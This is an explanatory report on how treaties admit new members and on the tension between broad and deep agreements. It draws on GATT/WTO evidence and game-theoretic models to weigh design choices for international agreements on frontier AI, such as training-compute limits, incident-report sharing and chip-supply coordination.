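# Accession and graduated membership: how an agreement among a few states can admit more, and what this means for frontier AI

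## What it means to join an agreement that others wrote

Accession is the act by which a state becomes a party to a treaty that other states have already negotiated. It matters because many international organizations start with far fewer members than their designers eventually hope to include, and expand over time, as *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) points out. Some admit new members in a single step, while others use graduated membership, a series of statuses with increasing rights and duties. The lowest status is usually observer, which allows a state to attend meetings but gives it no vote and few or no duties.

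Governments would face the same problem with an agreement on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Most frontier development takes place in the United States and China, so a few founding members could write rules that cover nearly all of it. Other states may become able to develop frontier AI later, and they would then be asked to accept a text they did not help write.

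### From signature to entry into force

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980), which dates from 1969 and has been in force since January 1980, sets out the law on making treaties. It defines a party as a state that has consented to a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Any other state is a non-party, which the convention calls a "third State". Under Article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a non-party without its consent. The law presumes that a non-party assents to a right until it indicates otherwise. But a non-party must accept an obligation expressly and in writing, so states that want to restrain an outsider by treaty must get it to agree.

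A state that helped to negotiate a treaty normally joins in two steps. First its representative signs. Later the state ratifies, formally confirming its consent, usually by depositing a document with the treaty's depositary, the state or organization that keeps the original. The United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003) explains that the gap between the two steps gives a government time to seek approval at home and pass any laws the treaty requires. Once it has signed, a state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

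Accession combines signature and ratification into one step. The state deposits a single document, without first signing the treaty, and this has the same legal effect as ratification. An acceding state is legally a full party, with the same obligations as the founders unless the treaty or the terms of its admission provide otherwise. If the parties amended the treaty before the state acceded, it ordinarily joins the amended version.

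The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966), the basis for the Vienna Convention, describes accession as normally the act of a state that did not take part in negotiating the treaty. But a state that negotiated the treaty and missed the deadline for signing it can also accede. Some states accede before a treaty enters into force, as Equatorial Guinea and what is now North Macedonia did with the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines.

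No state can accede merely because it wants to. Article 15 of the Vienna Convention recognizes three situations in which accession counts as consent:

- the treaty provides that the state in question may accede;
- there is other evidence that the negotiating states agreed that it might;
- all the parties have since agreed that it may.

The last of these routes is demanding because it gives every existing party a veto over each newcomer. It is the only route left if the drafters omit an accession clause and nothing else shows that they meant to let others in. That is a good reason to settle in the original text how others can join, while the founders still have a reason to compromise with one another.

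International law contains no general right to join treaties, so who may join depends on what the drafters of each treaty write. In 1962 the International Law Commission proposed opening treaties on matters of general interest to "every State" unless the text provided otherwise. Several governments wanted such treaties to be open even where the text restricted membership, while others objected to any presumption in favor of universal participation. The commission reconsidered the question in 1965, voted on several proposals and adopted none, and it dropped the subject in 1966.

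A treaty enters into force when it begins to bind the states that have consented to it. The drafters choose the conditions, and if they choose none, the treaty enters into force once every negotiating state has consented. Most modern treaties instead require consent from a set number of states. The 1956 convention on slavery needed two, and the statute of the International Criminal Court needed sixty. For a state that joins after the treaty has entered into force, it takes effect on the day of that state's consent or after a short delay, often about thirty days.

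Some treaties also specify which states must be in. The examples that the United Nations gives show how differently drafters have gone about this:

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force |
| --- | --- |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, 1987 | Eleven ratifications or accessions, from states representing at least two thirds of estimated world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986 |
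| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996 | Ratification by all 44 states on a list of countries with nuclear reactors |
| Kyoto Protocol on climate change, 1997 | 55 parties, including industrialized countries with at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 |

Such a condition protects early joiners from taking on the treaty's burdens while the main contributors to the problem stay out. It also gives leverage to the states whose membership it requires. Under the test-ban formula, any one listed state can keep the treaty from entering into force, whereas the Montreal formula allowed the treaty to take effect without some large consumers.

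### Treaties open to all, to some and to nobody else

Treaties that aim at universal membership, including many on disarmament, human rights and the environment, are usually open to "all States". Someone then has to decide what counts as a state. The UN Secretary-General, who is depositary for more than 500 treaties, declines to decide this himself and follows the General Assembly. He therefore does not accept instruments from Taiwan, which would leave an awkward gap in any agreement on AI chips because many of the most advanced ones are made there. During the Cold War, drafters tried to avoid quarrels over East Germany, North Korea and North Vietnam by using the "Vienna formula". It opens a treaty to members of the UN and its specialized agencies, to parties to the statute of the International Court of Justice, and to any other state that the General Assembly invites.

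Other treaties limit which states may join or attach conditions to joining. The 2003 agreement on railways in the Arab Mashreq, the eastern part of the Arab world, is open to members of the UN's regional commission for Western Asia. An outsider may accede only if every commission member that is a party approves. The 1992 International Sugar Agreement was nominally open to the governments of all states, but its council set the conditions. At the World Trade Organization, members approve the terms of each accession by a two-thirds majority. Almost any government may apply in the sugar and trade cases, so admission depends mainly on the conditions and who sets them.

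A closed treaty, such as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, has no provision for admitting other states. Another state can join only if all the existing parties later agree.

### Depth and breadth

Agreements can be compared by their breadth and depth. Breadth is the number of states that an agreement binds. Depth is the extent to which a treaty requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. This is the usual definition, and it comes from *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996). A treaty that obliges members to cut tariffs they were going to cut anyway has almost no depth, however large the cuts.

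A group of scholars had found that states mostly keep their treaties, with little need for punishment. Downs and colleagues replied that states choose which treaties to sign and mostly choose easy ones, much as a school orchestra with little time to rehearse can avoid mistakes by playing easy pieces. High compliance may therefore be weak evidence of how states would behave under a demanding treaty.

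They illustrate the point with a model of two states that each have tariffs of 100% and could agree to lower them together. In any one period each state does better by cheating, and as the cuts grow larger the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of the treaty. Each state keeps to the agreement because it expects the other to answer a violation by raising its own tariffs again for some time. In the model, a threat to do this for two periods is enough to support a cut of 5%. Even a threat to end cooperation permanently can support a cut of only about 37%. These numbers depend on the assumed payoffs and interest rate and are not real-world measurements, but it is plausible well beyond tariffs that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement.

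A few states with similar aims can agree on strict rules, but each further state whose consent they need may hold out for weaker ones. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a paper on a body that China has proposed, contrasts AI governance institutions that gather like-minded states and accept that they will stay small with the proposed organization, which would admit states whatever their political model. Participation in AI governance has been limited so far. Of the 193 members of the UN, 118 have taken part in none of seven major AI governance initiatives and only 7 have taken part in all of them, according to figures in *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026).

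A small group of states controls less of the problem than a large one. How much less depends on which states join as well as how many. The Montreal Protocol could start with eleven members, provided they accounted for enough of the problem. In AI, each state's share also changes over time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. A joint halt by the United States and China, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last a couple of years before the next closest developer caught up. These are rough guesses, and the pace of the field since then gives no reason to think they are too short. If they are even roughly right, an agreement between only these two countries could cover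 most of the problem when signed and much less of it soon afterwards.

### Three kinds of agreement on frontier AI

How much a state's absence matters depends on the agreement's purpose. Proposals for frontier AI agreements fall roughly into three kinds, though a single treaty could combine them.

One kind of agreement limits training. The draft by Scher and colleagues would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations, though they concede that the political will for this does not yet exist. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. This would be a very deep agreement, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit. A non-party that obtains enough chips could roughly catch up with the leading members, and Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements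 to Limit Frontier AI* that the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took only about four months. Membership can offer such a state security, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and some means of checking that its rivals have stopped as well.

Under another kind of agreement, states test models together and report incidents to one another. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) grades countries partly on joint evaluations and shared evaluation protocols. Reporting is patchy even within countries. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds that eight of the twenty, including Canada and Switzerland, don't require anyone to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI, and that none of the twenty requires anyone to combine reports from different companies. If a state stays outside the agreement,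 members may not learn of failures on its territory and may miss patterns that are visible only across many reports. By joining, the state can receive the other members' reports of near misses, vulnerabilities and emerging threats, along with the kind of defensive lessons that, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), organizations now mostly learn in isolation.

The remaining kind coordinates the supply chain. Frontier training needs thousands of specialized chips, and because few companies make them, governments may be able to track new chips from the factory onwards. The draft by Scher and colleagues also includes such coordination. Members would track chips, keep any cluster larger than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (or the equivalent) in monitored facilities, and restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, mainly to states outside the agreement. A state that hasn't joined can be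 a route for smuggled chips, or host them where inspectors aren't allowed. Joining can give it lawful access to hardware that members would otherwise refuse to sell it.

A treaty cannot bind a state that has not joined it, but members can also use export controls to affect that state without its consent, because the controls are duties they impose on their own exporters. Members have no comparable way to obtain incident reports from a state outside the agreement, which can keep them to itself.

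Anyone drafting such an agreement has to make a series of choices, which a new member would meet in roughly this order. The drafters decide which states to found it with and whether to begin with a small group. They settle who may apply, who can refuse an applicant, and whether members examine the applicant's laws and practice before voting. For states that are not ready, they can create a status short of membership or offer a non-binding text to endorse in the meantime. They then choose which duties a latecomer may defer and for how long, how to establish that other members can check its compliance, and how much say it will have over rules it did not write. Finally, they decide how to keep members to their promises after admission, when to suspend them, and how a state may leave.

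## Choosing the founding states and deciding whether to start small

An agreement can begin with the few states that want the most from it, or with every state willing to come to the first conference. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argue for beginning with the few. They expect the members of a large organization to end up cooperating more deeply if it started small than if it started large.

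Their argument starts from the fact that states differ in how much cooperation they want. Members vote on a single level of cooperation for the whole group, so it ends up near what the states in the middle prefer. If every state is a founder, the reluctant ones lower that level. The keen states therefore do better to found the agreement alone, set a demanding level, and admit others only as they become willing to accept it. In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Gilligan illustrates this with eleven states that pollute a shared body of water, ranked by how clean they want it to be, cleanest first. Under simple majority voting, a treaty among all eleven adopts the sixth state's preferred level. A treaty among the first five adopts the third state's stricter level, but the other six states go on polluting as before.

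The argument assumes that all members adopt the same level and that those that lose a vote comply. Gilligan doubts that the losers would comply, because a state can refuse to sign or can cheat, whereas a district that loses a vote in a national legislature has to obey the law. The argument also assumes that the founders know which states are keen, and that they can keep the others out for a time and attract them later. Finally, it assumes that the states left outside cannot undo the founders' work meanwhile, which is a strong assumption for AI.

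### An example with seven states

The following example and its numbers were invented for this report. Seven states prefer depths of 10, 9, 8, 6, 5, 5 and 4. Each will join if the depth is less than twice its preference, so a state that prefers 5 will accept anything under 10. If all seven join at once and the median preference sets the depth, the depth is 6 and all seven accept it.

Now suppose that the three keenest states start the agreement alone. They set its depth at their median, 9, and the treaty requires unanimity for any reduction. The states that prefer 6, 5 and 5 still find it worth joining. The last state would accept only a depth below 8, so it stays out.

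The result is different if the members recalculate the median after each entry, taking the midpoint when their number is even. The depth then falls from 9 to 8.5, then 8, then 7 as the next three states join. At 7 the last state is also willing to join, and its entry lowers the depth to 6. Downs and colleagues assumed a two-thirds majority, which gives a result in between in this example. The depth stays at 9 until the sixth state joins, when four of the six members want less. But one of those four prefers 8, and because the others need its vote, it can hold out for 8.

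| How the agreement forms | Members | Final depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All seven join at once and the median decides | 7 | 6 |
| Three found it; reductions need unanimity | 6 | 9 |
| Three found it; reductions need two thirds | 6 | 8 |
| Three found it; the median decides after each entry | 7 | 6 |

In this example the order of entry achieves nothing by itself. The founders preserve depth only if newcomers cannot vote it down.

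If every amendment requires unanimity, however, the states that prefer 5 would veto any attempt to go deeper than 9. In AI this could be a serious problem, because a ceiling on training computation becomes less restrictive as developers learn to build equally capable models with fewer operations. If members can't tighten the ceiling, the agreement gets shallower without anyone amending it. Founders could instead require unanimity to loosen a limit and a smaller majority to tighten it.

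Founders may also misjudge the states they admit. In *The Dynamics of Enlargement in International Organizations*, Gray, Lindstädt and Slapin simulated organizations whose members vote on one applicant per round for 150 rounds. They placed between 4 and 30 founders on a line with 100 positions. Each member votes for an applicant if it expects that applicant to move the organization's policy toward its own position, but members judge the positions of distant applicants less accurately than those of close ones. The researchers ran the simulation 300 times for each of 100 founding groups. The median member's position shifted most where the founders were few and clustered in separate parts of the line. The model probably overstates the danger, because its members admit applicants only by mistake.

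Something similar seems to have happened in Mercosur. Four South American states founded it in 1991 as a bloc with a pro-market agenda, and later admitted Hugo Chávez's Venezuela, whose oil attracted Brazil and Argentina after their economic crises. Gray and colleagues quote a former Brazilian foreign minister who called admitting Venezuela a "tremendous error" made in the belief that the members could influence Chávez. A frontier AI agreement founded by the United States and China alone would have the kind of small, divided founding group that drifted most in the simulations, though every simulated group had at least four members.

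### Letting members take on different duties

Gilligan mainly objects to the assumption that every member must adopt the same level. The Montreal and Kyoto Protocols both allowed different levels for different countries. If two states have agreed to pollute very little, it isn't clear why admitting a third, more reluctant state should make them pollute more. The third state wants a generous allowance for itself, but not for its neighbors.

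In Gilligan's model, each state i would choose pollution level zᵢ if left alone, and it wants every other state to emit nothing. Its payoff is −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − Σxⱼ², where xᵢ is its actual pollution and the sum covers all the other states. One state proposes a treaty that lists the members and sets a separate limit for each. If any invited state refuses, there is no treaty in that round and another state may get to propose. After the treaty takes effect, members respond to cheating by returning to their old levels for a set time.

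Gilligan works through a case with four states that would each emit 1 unit without a treaty and a reluctant fifth that would emit 2:

| Pollution | No treaty | Treaty without the reluctant state | Treaty with all five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proposing state | 1 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the three other keen states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Reluctant state | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

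Including the reluctant state makes the agreement deeper as well as broader. When that state cuts its pollution, the other signatories become better off than they need to be to sign. The proposer can therefore ask them for larger cuts, which benefit the other members in turn. The proposer pollutes slightly more than it would under the smaller treaty, but the other states' cuts far outweigh this.

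The result depends on a rule that no treaty takes effect until every invited state accepts. The reluctant state would be better off if the others went ahead without it, with a payoff of −0.55 instead of −0.74. It signs only because the alternative is no treaty for the time being. Gilligan acknowledges the rule as a limitation, since real treaties seldom have such a rule.

Some duties in an AI agreement could differ in the way Gilligan describes. Members could pay different amounts toward joint testing, supply different numbers of evaluators, or follow different timetables. Each could also have its own cap on the chips in its monitored data centers, much as parties to the Montreal Protocol had their own levels of CFCs (chlorofluorocarbons, the main ozone-depleting chemicals).

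A ban on large training runs is harder to vary from member to member. If the limit of 10^24 operations that Scher and colleagues propose applied to every member but one, the exempt state could build the systems that the treaty exists to prevent. Chip tracking rules are also hard to vary, because smugglers would buy through whichever member kept the poorest records. Incident reports can be combined only if they use the same definitions. Gilligan accepts that the purpose of some agreements is to settle on a single policy, and expects a trade-off between breadth and depth to be more likely when all members must do the same thing.

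So the argument for a small, keen founding group applies better to a training ban than to joint testing. Unfortunately, outsiders can also do the most harm under a training ban.

### What happened as the GATT and the WTO grew

There is little evidence on the trade-off, mainly because depth is hard to measure. The few studies that compare agreements at their founding have found little sign that broad ones are shallower, but a trade-off could still appear as an organization grows. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) tests for one in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began operating in 1948, and in the WTO, which replaced it in 1995.

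They measured an institution's depth by how much more two countries traded when both were members, and tested whether this difference changed with the number of members. Their data cover each country's annual imports from every other country from 1948 to 2012, with about 681,000 observations. The estimates allow for lasting features of each pair of countries, such as distance, and anything that affected one country's imports or exports as a whole in a given year.

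In 1948, when the GATT had ten members, membership was associated with roughly 20% more trade between them. By around 1964, when it had about 60 members, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The WTO's effect was nearly 50% when it started with 98 members, but it also became indistinguishable from zero at about 148 members, which the WTO had reached by 2005. Later members had generally faced stricter entry terms than earlier ones, which should have strengthened the effect as membership grew.

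Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making. A state that lost a dispute under the GATT could block the ruling against it. When the rules restricted tariffs, governments switched to other barriers, and new rules against those barriers needed everyone's agreement. The founding agreement permitted majority votes, but the members soon stopped relying on them. Consensus gave them roughly the protection that the founders in the seven-state example wanted, and it left them unable to keep up with new ways of evading the rules.

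The evidence that the effect on trade shrinks as membership grows is stronger for the WTO than for the GATT. When Bearce and colleagues used a different statistical method that also keeps very small and zero trade flows, they found no GATT effect at any size, and so no decline. The WTO's effect still shrank, and was significant only below about 125 members. The institutions' age could also explain the pattern, because negotiators tend to make the easy tariff cuts first and both institutions grew as they got older. Controlling for age weakens the pattern for the WTO but does not remove it.

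It is also unclear how much of the trouble latecomers caused. The WTO's appeals body needs three judges to hear a case, and by December 2019 it had one, because the United States had repeatedly vetoed appointments. The United States was a founder and could have done this in a smaller organization too. An AI agreement that gave each founder a veto over enforcement could fail in the same way with only two or three members.

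### Can one outsider defeat everyone?

How much a small agreement can achieve depends on what outsiders can do to it. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) models a problem where every contribution helps, such as slowing climate change. All countries in the model are identical and can join or leave freely at any moment. The agreement requires each member to give the other members' welfare some weight between 0 and 1. A high weight makes the agreement tight, like the Kyoto Protocol, and a low weight makes it loose, like the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets countries set their own commitments.

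A member contributes as long as

[1 + w(m − 1)] × (1 − e^(−r(T − t))) / r ≥ c

Here w is the weight, m the number of members, r the discount rate, T − t the time left until a fixed end date, and c the cost of one unit. The first part counts the beneficiaries, with the member itself counting as one and each partner as w. The second part is what one unit is worth to one country over the time that remains. The agreement settles at the smallest membership that satisfies the condition. Each member stays because the others would stop contributing if it left, and no extra country joins because its costs would exceed its gains.

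Colombo and colleagues give an example with 120 countries, a discount rate of 0.1, a cost of 12 and an end date ten years away. Under their formula, a tight agreement with a weight of 0.8 grows from 3 members to 16 in nine years, while a loose one with a weight of 0.2 grows from 6 to 60. The loose agreement stops producing contributions earlier, after 9.5 years instead of 9.9, but welfare is higher under it while both last. This is nearly the opposite of the advice to start with a few states and strict terms.

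Membership grows in this model because each contribution has less time to produce benefits as the end date approaches, so it takes more members to make contributing worthwhile. The growth has little to do with persuading reluctant states, and without an end date the membership never changes. Colombo and colleagues compare their results with six real treaties, including the Kyoto Protocol, which went from 5 parties to 192. The comparison only weakly supports the model, since most successful treaties gain parties over time and many other theories would predict the same.

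Sharing incident reports resembles the problem in this model. Each state that joins adds its own reports, and a state that stays out deprives the members only of the reports it would have sent. Three states could benefit from starting such an exchange now, and loose terms would help attract more.

In a weakest-link problem, by contrast, one participant that does too little can undo what all the others have achieved. Disease eradication is the standard example. As long as one country had smallpox, every country had to guard against it. A ban on building AI systems that could endanger everyone would be much the same, because if one state built such a system, members of the agreement would be as exposed to it as outsiders.

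Still, not every state has to join at the start. Gilligan notes that a treaty to clean up the Black Sea needs only the states on its shores. A training ban similarly needs only the states able to carry out large training runs, but that group can grow. A small founding group makes sense only if its members can delay capable outsiders long enough to recruit them, most plausibly by controlling the supply of chips. Scher and colleagues guess that a halt by the two leading countries would hold for a couple of years, which gives some idea of how much time there might be.

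Coordinating the chip supply falls somewhere in between. A few states control most chip production, so a small group of the right ones could achieve a lot, but losing one important producer would leave a large gap. A few smuggled chips would do limited damage unless the buyers could gather enough for a major training run.

### Requiring a share of the problem before the treaty takes effect

An entry-into-force threshold lets states ratify a burdensome limit without being bound until enough of their rivals have ratified too. The threshold also discourages free-riding, because a state that waits for others to act risks having no treaty. Gilligan compares this choice to voting, since each state may leave ratification to the others, and they all regret it if too many do. Once the threshold is safely met, the remaining states can free-ride as they could without one.

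When the Montreal Protocol entered into force in 1989, its members were 29 states and the European Community. Together they accounted for 82% of world CFC consumption, well above the protocol's threshold of two thirds.

The threshold determines who can block the treaty. If the required share is X%, any state with more than (100 − X)% has a veto. Under the Montreal formula, any state with more than a third of consumption had one. The Kyoto Protocol required 55% of industrialized countries' emissions, and no single country had the 45% needed to block it alone. But once the United States declined to ratify, the others could not reach 55% without Russia, which gave Russia a good deal of bargaining power.

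An AI agreement might enter into force once eight states have ratified it, provided that data centers on their territory hold at least 90% of the world's AI computing capacity. Suppose that state A has 70%, state B has 15%, and the rest of the world has 15%. With a threshold of 80%, the agreement could take effect without B, because A and some of the smaller states would be enough. With a threshold of 90%, it needs both A and B, but any group of smaller states with more than 10% between them can also block it. If the aim is only to include both leaders, it is easier to name them in the text.

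Drafters would also have to decide how to measure each state's share of computing power. Companies rent computing power abroad, so a state's share by location may be very different from its share by ownership. Counting by location suits a treaty that relies on inspecting data centers, while counting by ownership suits one that imposes duties on companies. Drafters would also need a common unit for different types of chips, such as the number of Nvidia H100s that would do the same work. Nobody can count secret data centers directly, so the members' share may look larger than it is unless someone checks the figures against chip sales.

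The date at which states' shares are measured also matters. The Montreal Protocol used consumption in 1986, before the treaty existed, so no state could change its share by building more factories. AI capacity grows so quickly that shares from a fixed year could be badly out of date by the time enough states had ratified. A regularly updated count would be more accurate, but a state could then build data centers partly to increase its leverage.

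A threshold for chip-supply coordination should count the production of advanced chips, not the chips in use, which again raises the problem of Taiwan's status. An agreement to share incident reports hardly needs a threshold, since even two members can benefit. A training ban needs a high one, but a few holdouts could then keep the ban from ever taking effect, as several have done with the nuclear test ban. Drafters could reduce this risk by putting two thresholds in the same treaty. Reporting and joint testing would begin after a few ratifications, and the ban would take effect once members held 90% of computing capacity.

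## Deciding who may apply and who can refuse them

Founders can leave the decision about a new member to the applicant, tie it to published criteria, or keep it for themselves. Actual treaties often mix these approaches:

| Agreement | Who decides | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | The applicant | None |
| World Health Organization, for UN members | The applicant | None |
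| World Health Organization, for other states | The organization's assembly | Simple majority |
| United Nations | The Security Council, then the General Assembly | Nine of 15 with no veto by a permanent member, then two thirds |
| WTO | The members | Two thirds on paper, consensus in practice |
| NATO | The members, whose national authorities must also ratify | Unanimity |

Open accession is quick, and no state can complain that its rivals kept it out. That helps if the members later want outsiders to treat the treaty's limits as a standard for everyone. But open accession also lets in states that don't mean to comply. North Korea acceded to the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, did not conclude the required inspection agreement until 1992, and announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

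Published criteria set out what applicants must do, but someone must judge whether they have done it. The World Health Organization can admit most states without a vote because they qualify through UN membership, which is a matter of record. When members vote on whether an applicant meets vaguer criteria, the criteria restrain them very little. The UN itself requires an applicant to be "peace-loving" and able and willing to carry out the duties in the UN Charter. In 1948 the International Court of Justice advised that members could not add conditions, such as demanding that another state be admitted at the same time. The Soviet Union and the Western powers went on blocking each other's candidates anyway, until a bargain in 1955 brought in sixteen states at once.

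A vote without criteria gives the members the most control. They can keep out a state they expect to cheat, which helps keep the agreement effective. But they can also refuse a well-qualified state for other reasons, and outsiders may come to see the agreement as a club for friends. The higher the required majority, the fewer members it takes to refuse a state. Under some agreements, including the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a state from outside the negotiating group can be invited only if every party consents.

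International bodies and agreements on AI already use all these approaches. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* classifies fifteen of them by how they admit members. Four are open to any state, four screen for shared values such as democracy and human rights, and one selects by capability. The other six are regional or otherwise restricted. The paper also gives each a point for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. The four open to any state score between 1 and 3 out of 5, and the four that screen for values score 3 or 4. The open ones have so far tended to have weaker institutions, though fifteen cases can't establish that one causes the other.

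### Political alignment in the GATT and the WTO

The GATT's rules set no economic or political conditions for entry. A working party, open to any member, examined each applicant's policies and negotiated the terms of its entry. Davis and Wilf, in *Joining the Club* (2017), asked whether countries joined because trade mattered to them or because they were politically close to the members.

The study recorded when each country could first apply, when it applied and when it joined, from 1948 to 2014. Almost a quarter of countries applied in their first eligible year and 45% within five years, but others waited for decades. The study measured political closeness in three ways: how democratic a country was, on a scale from −10 to 10; how closely its votes in the UN General Assembly matched those of the United States, on a scale from −100 to 100; and how many of its allies were already members.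 It then estimated how each measure related to the yearly rate of first applications among countries that had not yet applied, allowing for the size of the economy, wealth, openness to trade and several other differences.

| Difference between two countries | Associated difference in the yearly rate of applying |
| --- | --- |
| One more point on the democracy scale | 5.7% higher |
| One more point of similarity to US votes in the UN | 1.3% higher |
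| One more ally that is already a member | 6.2% higher |

These effects compound, so a country at the top of the democracy scale would apply at about three times the rate of one at the bottom. For UN voting, Davis and Wilf compared a score of about −44, Bulgaria's average in the early 1980s, with one of about −6, Bolivia's average from 1948 to 1987. A country with the higher score was 23 percentage points more likely to apply in the first eligible year. The gap in the probability of having applied by a given year was widest in the 39th year, at 32 points.

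Trade explained less about when countries applied. Economies more open to trade applied sooner in the simplest version of the analysis, but the link was not statistically significant once the political measures were included. The share of a country's trade with existing members made no consistent difference, but larger economies did apply sooner.

Among the 80 countries that had to negotiate their entry, those that voted more like the United States finished faster. There is weaker evidence that democracies also finished faster, and having more allies among the members made no clear difference. Many allies had joined as founders or former colonies and never had to negotiate.

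Until 1994, the GATT admitted former colonies without negotiations or a vote, so members had no say over them. Even among these countries, those politically closer to existing members applied sooner. Some of the pattern must therefore come from what applicants wanted.

Davis and Wilf acknowledge that this kind of data cannot prove causes. Voting with the United States may partly reflect support for markets that trade statistics would miss, so the results may understate how much economic policy mattered. Individual cases make the political explanation more convincing. When Japan sought entry in the 1950s, the United States offered better access to its market to members that cut tariffs for Japan, and Japan got in without making many concessions. South Korea joined in 1967 after three meetings of its working party, having heard beforehand that a gesture toward lower tariffs would be enough.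 Poland joined the same year with a non-market economy, when the United States hoped to loosen Poland's ties to Moscow. Bulgaria, which was closer to the Soviet Union, applied in 1986, but nothing happened until 1990.

Davis extended the argument beyond trade in *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023), which draws on the membership rules of more than three hundred international organizations. The book compares these organizations to social clubs, whose members can favor friends and shut out rivals. Davis finds this kind of selection even in organizations that present themselves as universal or deal with a narrow technical subject. An applicant's alliances and foreign policy can matter more than its record on the subject the organization handles.

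### Who has joined China's AI organization

If politics influences who applies as well as who gets in, an agreement with open membership will not attract every state. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in July 2025 with no political test for entry, is the main current example of wide recruitment in AI.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Sputnik's *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026) includes China in that count. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists ten African and twelve Asian signatories, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela.

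Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) lists eight more countries that signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brings the total to 37, but the ministry counted 38 founding members in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026* (2026). The identity of the 38th is unclear. China evidently let states that signed after the ceremony count as founders, which rewards them for joining early without giving up much.

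Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, and the Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed this three days later. Russia's government has also accepted the agreement, in a decision published on 18 November. The government told its foreign ministry to notify China, so China is probably the depositary.

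Searches in English, Chinese and Russian did not turn up the text of the agreement or its accession article, so it is unclear whether a new applicant can simply accede or needs the members' approval, and how many ratifications the agreement requires. The Chinese Foreign Ministry has said that it would "welcome and expect more countries to join", but that leaves open who could refuse them. President Xi Jinping announced in July that the organization had come into being, but in November the ministry said it was still working to get the organization up and running.

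Joining seems to require little of members. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a regional communications body to which six of the first signatories belong, lists the main functions as harmonizing technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source AI. It mentions no limits on AI development. An organization with these aims can admit almost anyone, because a member that does nothing does the others little harm.

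Before the signing, *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* predicted that the members would mostly be developing countries, with little overlap with the Global Partnership on AI, a body founded mainly by advanced economies. It expected states to sort themselves this way even if nobody excluded them. The members do appear to be mostly developing countries. Brazil and Serbia belong to both bodies, but the signatories named so far do not include the United States or any EU member. The organization has therefore gained many states, but not the other country that leads frontier development.

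### Should members be free to choose?

Discretion over admission has advantages. Davis and Wilf point out that admitting protectionist allies gave the GATT more chance to influence policy over time, since countries that already had liberal trade policies would have had little left to change. Members can also offer entry in exchange for something else. In 2005 the United States and European governments let Iran's WTO application move forward to encourage Iran in talks about its nuclear program.

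For some kinds of AI cooperation, a state's fitness to join also depends on political trust. States that test models together and report incidents to one another reveal weaknesses that an attacker could use. A government might meet every published criterion and still pass what it learns to its own hackers. Members would therefore have good reason to consider an applicant's foreign policy as well as its laws.

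The argument is much weaker for an agreement that limits training. Its members most need to restrain the capable states they trust least, and those states stay free to train if members admit only their friends. Members of the trade system could keep rivals waiting. China applied in 1986, GATT members suspended the talks after the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, and China did not join until 2001. Davis and Wilf estimate that China's trade in 2001 might have been more than twice as large if it had joined in 1989. The delay was expensive but did not expose the members to any new danger, whereas a training ban could not hold for twelve years with a capable state outside it.

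Discretion also weakens the incentive to reform. A government that expects to be refused on political grounds has little reason to set up an inspectorate or pass a chip-tracking law to qualify. It therefore makes sense to open a training limit to any state that accepts the limit and the inspections, and to keep more discretion over who receives sensitive reports.

### How one member can hold up an applicant

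Discretion does the most damage when a single member can use it alone. Iran applied to join the WTO in 1996, but the United States prevented the members from setting up a working party until 2005. Iran itself took four years to submit the required memorandum on its trade policies, and from 2011 to 2015 the members could not agree on a chairperson for the working party. The application did not reach a vote, so the two-thirds rule for approving new members never applied.

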